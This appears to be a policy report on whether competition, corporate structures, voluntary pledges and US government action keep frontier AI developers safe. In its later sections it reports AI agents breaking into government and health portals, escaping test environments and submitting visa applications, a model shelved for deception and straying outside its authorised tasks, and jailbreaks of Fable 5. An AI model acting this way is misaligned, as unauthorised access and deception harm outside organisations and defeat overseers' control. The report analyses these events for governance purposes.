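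The finding is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. But a later global study, described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), linked agencies' market power to stricter ratings. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose after a Japanese agency won official recognition in the United States and weakened S&P's position in Japan. The evidence from credit ratings is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the evidence from car inspections.

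### When competition saves lives

Competition sometimes makes a service safer. In 2006 England's National Health Service (NHS) began requiring that patients who needed planned treatment be offered a choice of at least four hospitals. Hospitals received a fixed price per patient, so they could attract more patients only by being better or more convenient. The reform should have mattered most to hospitals with many competitors nearby, and researchers used this to measure its effect.

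*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper et al., 2011) found that heart attack deaths then fell faster in more competitive areas. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, but their survival is a reasonable sign of how well the hospital is run.

Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) later found less encouraging results using more years of data. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, they followed about 593,000 emergency patients from 2002 to 2010. The reform cut the death rate for hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, which is large compared with the average of 3.5%, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 1.22 points. They found no statistically significant effect for heart attacks or strokes. Competition probably saved some lives, but the number is very uncertain.

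An earlier NHS experiment, in the 1990s, turned out worse. Hospitals competed mainly on price, and there was little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter but heart attack patients were more likely to die. Hospitals improved their prices and waiting times, which buyers could see.

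Fixed prices cannot fully explain the better result after 2006, because New York also fixed the price of emissions tests. The more important difference is what customers want. Patients want to survive, so competing for them gives hospitals a reason to be safe, provided patients can tell which hospitals are good. Competing for drivers gives testing stations a reason to pass dirty cars, because the drivers want their cars to pass and other people breathe the exhaust.

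The Chilean study offers slight support for this. Stations became more lenient about safety checks as well as emissions, yet Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. One possible reason is that owners notice bad brakes and fix them or drive more carefully, whereas few people repair a car to reduce the pollution their neighbours breathe. But accidents have many other causes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

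AI developers sell something that resembles both services. A company that buys a coding assistant cares whether it deletes files or leaks data, and will often find out if it does. Competition should push developers towards safety on these matters, as it seems to have done with hip fractures. But the company has little reason to care whether the developer spent enough time testing the model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. It may even prefer a laxer developer, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some harmless ones. A customer who gets too many refusals can go elsewhere, much like a driver whose car has failed a test.

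Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt others. Markets discourage the first kind much more effectively. Trout describes AI companies as in an existential race for market share, which encourages them to devote too little of their research to safety. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion that insurers should help, but the economic argument doesn't depend on his job.

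### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Leading developers have written competitive pressure into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

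To use the exception, OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, then say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception as soon as it appeared.

The conditions do some good, because OpenAI has to stay more careful than the offending rival and so cannot use the clause to become the least careful company in the industry. But the condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a model that helps people break into computers, a second such model may add little to the danger, and a third even less. Several companies could each make this argument honestly and end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted. OpenAI's leadership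 also decides whether the conditions are met, with oversight from a board committee.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by August the company was rewriting it, after one unreleased model broke into Hugging Face and another possibly reached a critical level of hacking ability.

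Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and argued that some precautions do society much less good if only one company takes them. That is true of precautions against theft. If five companies have equally dangerous models and four guard them badly, thieves can steal one of the four. It is less true of precautions against losing control of a model, which protect people whatever other companies do.

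Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required specific safeguards for each level of danger a model reached, and the company was supposed to hold back until those safeguards were ready. But the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 24 February 2026) separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. It relies more heavily on published documents, namely a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned improvements and "Risk Reports" on the dangers of the company's models, with provision for outside review. The company presented these changes in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) as a way to build on what had worked and make its decisions more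 transparent.

Time magazine reported that in the new version Anthropic also promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

A promise to slow down when ahead is close to what the race model predicts, since the leader in that model has room to take precautions in proportion to its lead. But the promise may never take effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI are tied in the public rankings and either could sincerely say that it isn't in the lead.

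Commentators disagree mainly about whether the change was an improvement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on firm barriers to release and replaced them with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI prefers honesty about these constraints to promises that the company would not keep, but worries that other developers will treat the new version as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

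None of these clauses proves that competition has made a particular model less safe, but they show that the companies expect a rival's carelessness to affect how careful they themselves can be. There is also some evidence of haste. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Better automated tests might account for part of that, though outsiders can't tell how much.

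### Competing on trust

Defenders of competition reply that safety is part of what a developer sells. A bank that gives a model access to its customers' accounts wants to trust the company behind it, and a serious accident could send the bank to a rival. Becker and Milbourn cite theoretical work in which competition strengthens the incentive to protect a reputation, because losing it matters more when customers have an alternative. They also cite research finding that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and everyone soon learns whether the forecasts were right.

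The spread of safety frameworks is probably the best evidence in AI that one company's precautions can raise the standard for its rivals. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the new version of Anthropic's policy, credits the policy with getting the other two companies to write theirs and with inspiring the framework requirements in the California and New York laws. GovAI worries that the same influence could now lower the standard across companies.

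Fable 5's hidden safeguards also support the reply. Anthropic corrected them within two days because it was losing the trust of customers who could take their business elsewhere. But the abuse affected those customers' own work. Customers have never left a developer in large numbers because it tested a model too little for dangers to outsiders. Anthropic has gained many business customers while presenting itself as the careful company, but they may just have liked its coding tools.

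AI developers also partly share a reputation. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. If one developer's accident would make the public distrust all of them, that developer bears only part of the damage, and even careful developers can suffer for it.

Credit rating agencies also insisted that they depended on their reputations. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, a former Moody's executive, called the agency's track record its "bread and butter". If Becker and Milbourn are right, Moody's ratings still got worse as its competitor Fitch grew. They conclude that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. That is a sensible reading of their evidence, but it leaves open how many frontier AI developers would be a modest number.

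### Checks or time

When AI developers are more evenly matched, the checks on deliberate abuse are stronger, but each developer has less time to be careful. A developer six months ahead of everyone else could spend three months on extra tests and still release first. Until rivals caught up, though, its customers would have no equally good alternative, and people it attacked would have no equally strong model for defense. If it were only two weeks ahead, customers could leave almost at once and victims could defend themselves, but the developer would lose its lead if it spent three months on extra tests.

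Fewer competitors would mean less time pressure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Barahona and colleagues recommend a single inspection firm for each market in Chile. But each Chilean firm would hold a government concession, charge a price set in advance, and could lose the business if inspectors caught it cheating. A single leading AI developer in the United States would face none of these conditions.

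## How far can a company's own promises be relied on?

If neither the law nor rivals restrain a developer, only its own promises are left. A company can publish a safety framework, write a public mission into its charter, give power over its board to people with no stake in its profits, let outsiders inspect it, or sign a joint pledge with competitors. The value of each commitment depends on who can change or enforce it and what the company loses by breaking it.

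A company can rewrite its own safety framework, which limits how far the framework can be relied on. Promises about who controls the company are harder to change.

### A public mission in the charter

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

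The people affected cannot sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and they need 2% of the shares in a private company but only $2 million worth in a listed one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November and values the company at very roughly $1.4 trillion. A 2% stake would be worth about $28 billion, so listing made it far easier for a shareholder to bring a case.

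A lawsuit against directors over a decision to release a model would be hard to win. The law protects a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it, and few release decisions would be that unreasonable. Securities law may matter more, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

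Anthropic's main addition to the standard corporate structure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust was originally meant to commit the company to safety while still letting investors profit. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

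The trustees' check on the company is indirect. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace a director who approved a reckless release, but they don't vote on the release. Vacancies can also weaken the trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user loops, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats in early October, but one of the four was empty. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie.

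The October filing added a special share for the seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, those shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. That would fall to about 2% if the founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, but the special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. The special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The filing warns that public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

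The trust's new terms protect Anthropic from investors who would push it to move faster and less carefully. Under the earlier terms, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. They do much less to prevent misuse by the company itself, because the people best placed to misuse the models can now overrule the trust.

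### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the directors of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation on conditions. Directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to halt a release.

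On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, since the committee's power covers releases directly and two public officials can hold OpenAI to the agreement. But the foundation and the business have had nearly the same directors, so the directors largely oversee themselves. The agreement could also change. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, an expert interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

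*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines whether any of this affects what companies do. It compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry, concludes that all three end up putting money ahead of mission when the two conflict, mainly because AI is so expensive that they must keep raising funds.

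Anthropic cannot comfortably stop growing. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. But commercial pressure does not determine everything these companies do. Withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held something back again in the autumn. The comparison with Alphabet is more informative. If Alphabet, which has no special corporate structure, behaves much like Anthropic and OpenAI, which do, then those structures probably have little effect.

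### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can discover a broken promise that a board never hears about. In autumn 2026, both leading developers gave evaluators much more access than before. Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
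|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | Mid-November |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

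Anthropic's terms allow deeper scrutiny, but OpenAI's cover more outside evaluators, which makes it less likely that all of them miss the same problem. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish than METR. The redaction clauses in both companies' terms matter a good deal, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October study showed.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is accurate about access but not about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they report to an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave.

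Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

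The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither the investigation nor the messages are public. A company needs to be able to punish leaks, including leaks by safety staff. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a researcher who sees three colleagues lose their jobs may well decide to tell METR less. California's new law doesn't help much, because it protects employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator.

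### What companies did with earlier pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make voluntary commitments on matters such as outside testing, security and labelling of AI-generated content. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to grade 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

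Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guards its parameters well without describing how could still score zero. The low scores therefore mix broken promises with promises that nobody outside can check. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a pledge, one that can't be checked is nearly as bad as a broken one.

A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. By late 2025, METR listed published frameworks from 12 of them. In August 2025, a group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing proper safety information about it. Google got some bad press but said it was keeping its commitments.

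The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers got a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The grades partly reflect the institute's own standards, but the order of the companies is informative. The gap between the top three and the rest suggests that voluntary restraint varies widely between companies.

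### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's version is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an external auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

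This is a sensible design, close to how large companies control their finances. But a listed company must publish audited accounts, and officials can prosecute it for false ones. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports under the Accord. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for breaking it but did not say what they would be.

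The Accord originally had no dates, but the six companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

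The Accord sets dates, which is a useful improvement on the 2023 commitments because in January anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is. But the dates don't determine how good the audit has to be. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a small firm and giving it three weeks and a narrow question.

Set side by side, the promises look like this:

| Promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
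|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | State attorneys general, where a state law applies | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders, normally by majority vote | Shareholders with enough stock | A lawsuit that is hard to win |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trustees | Directors may lose their seats |
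| OpenAI's safety conditions | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The attorneys general | Legal action by a state |
| Access for evaluators | The company, within any contract | The evaluator, by publishing or leaving | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | The signatories | Nobody | Bad publicity and an annoyed president |

A president's annoyance may be a bigger problem than it sounds for companies that sell to the government or need its permits. But it is unpredictable and may have little to do with safety.

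### When companies held back

Companies can keep their word even when enforcement is weak. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

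OpenAI made this decision in a very close race, with no regulator ordering it to. But customers would have wanted the same decision, because a coding agent that lies about its work and acts outside its task is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. The case is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release when the unsafe model is also a poor product. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a model that customers would love but that would harm other people.

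Anthropic's pause had less to do with product quality. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

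The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One would expect the effect to be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and nobody else has stopped. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions and doesn't count any benefit to Anthropic's security from the extra time, but it gives a fair idea of how little one company can slow an industry.

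The pause also shows how poorly a company's documents predict its conduct. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the share filing as ruling out slowing down unilaterally, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. Anthropic then did more than the filing had led him to expect. Nothing bound the company, so it could also do less next time.

### Promises a company cannot keep

A company can keep a promise about a model's behaviour only if it knows what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. According to Görgen, OpenAI had not noticed them.

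Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted the Australian case. It has since apologised.

Görgen also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned management, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The employees were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If the report is accurate, OpenAI could hardly have kept even a sincere promise to contain its models.

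Other companies besides OpenAI have had such incidents. Mascellino counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications in October. The White House task force on AI then told companies to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

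### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves for much longer. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws and the public's distrust of the whole industry, so at the end of the decade they adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members of the industry's trade association had to accept codes of conduct on pollution, safety and openness, but the association did not make them prove to an outsider that they followed the codes.

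*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme against the US government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, comparing each company's pollution with what was normal for plants of its size and type. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than average beforehand, and afterwards they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox suspected that some members were using the programme's good name as cover. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) reported a similar result, with members' plants producing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

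More encouragingly, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, cut accidents by more than two-thirds. The programme seems to have worked where members already had a strong reason to be careful, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news. With a slow release of chemicals, the neighbours bear most of the harm. This suggests that AI companies will keep promises to prevent spectacular failures better than promises to prevent less visible harm to outsiders.

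Self-regulation has worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects and grades every plant and presents the grades to the utilities' chief executives as a group, so the head of a badly run utility has to face the others. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000, though government rules also became stricter over that period and account for part of the drop.

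Joseph Rees (1994) studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere would ruin them all. That belief did not always make them fix their problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did too little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its top executives left within about a year. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

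According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up an industry body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch in early 2027. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without the government. It could still be useful, because developers know more about their models than any official does and each has reason to fear another's accident. But the United States has no AI regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. If a member ignored the new body's inspectors, the other members could complain or expel it, but it could go on training models.

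### Depending on one careful company

Suppose one developer is far ahead and its leaders are very careful. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that the company stops being careful, because the founders fall out, a new chief executive has other priorities, or money runs short. The chance that it is still careful after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but it doesn't look high given the industry's history. OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice, and in 2023 its board fired its chief executive and had to reinstate him within five days.

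Under Anthropic's plan for its founders' departure, their special share lapses once fewer than three remain, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In October its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are serious people with no shares in the company to protect. But trustees choose their own successors, so the public would have no say in who came next, and the agreement governing the trust is not public.

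Even careful people make mistakes, and a company that answers mainly to itself has few ways to discover them. Its leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer if they stay ahead, so any precaution that would lose them that lead will look dangerous. In its filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A leader who believes this, and also thinks the rivals are less careful, has an honest reason to take risks that an outsider might refuse.

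## What happens when a government steps in without settled rules?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. The administration had published no rules on when it would force a model offline or ask a company to limit a launch.

### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because he worried that the policy would hurt American competitiveness. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the government's review of new models from 90 days to 30. Developers had reason to care about the difference,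 because at the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by more than three-quarters in 90.

The order gave officials 60 days to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. Under the order's wording, the review would come before even a limited release like Project Glasswing, although news reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described a review before public release.

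Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order itself therefore creates no licence requirement, but the clause doesn't promise developers that the government won't impose one by other means. Other clauses preserve agencies' existing powers and prevent anyone from suing to enforce the order. Just Security pointed out that the president would have needed a statute, existing or new, to impose licensing lawfully. Ten days later, the Commerce Department tried to impose it under an existing statute.

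### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models, found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Axios reported that officials gave the company 90 minutes. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

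The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to involve asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), named eight other models that it said could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check the claim.

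British testers had found a weakness that sounds worse. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found a complete universal jailbreak. It isn't clear whether the British work influenced the Commerce Department.

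On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and a large amount of computing power for testing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's June letter also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases". The letter did not explain this commitment, so the public doesn't know everything that Anthropic agreed to.

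### GPT-5.6 starts with a limited preview

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

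OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. In an interview that day, relayed by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the process.

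Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6. A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was probably right about the law. But Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and OpenAI waited until they had.

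### Is this licensing?

Licensing means that a company may not release a model until an authority has approved it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now has such a system in practice. No single step created it, in his view, but the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, roughly as a licensing authority would. The export controls on Fable 5 made it hard to believe that compliance was voluntary, because every other developer saw what might happen if it declined.

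In June, Dean Ball, who used to work in Trump's White House, reached the same conclusion as the Center, a left-leaning think tank that could be expected to criticize Trump. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that everyone at the frontier now needs explicit approval, whatever the official policy is.

The best evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the government official in charge of export controls. At a congressional hearing in July, he was asked whether the next company would come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). That penalty for staying out makes the voluntary process close to compulsory.

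Conner's argument has three weak points. He calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order, but Section 3(c) never restricted the Commerce Department's other powers. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had also been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Fable 5 went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. Finally, two cases within a month are thin evidence of a permanent system.

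### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and declined to publish it. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access could restrain internal deployment, which hardly any other American rule does, but only for a month and only if the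 developer takes part.

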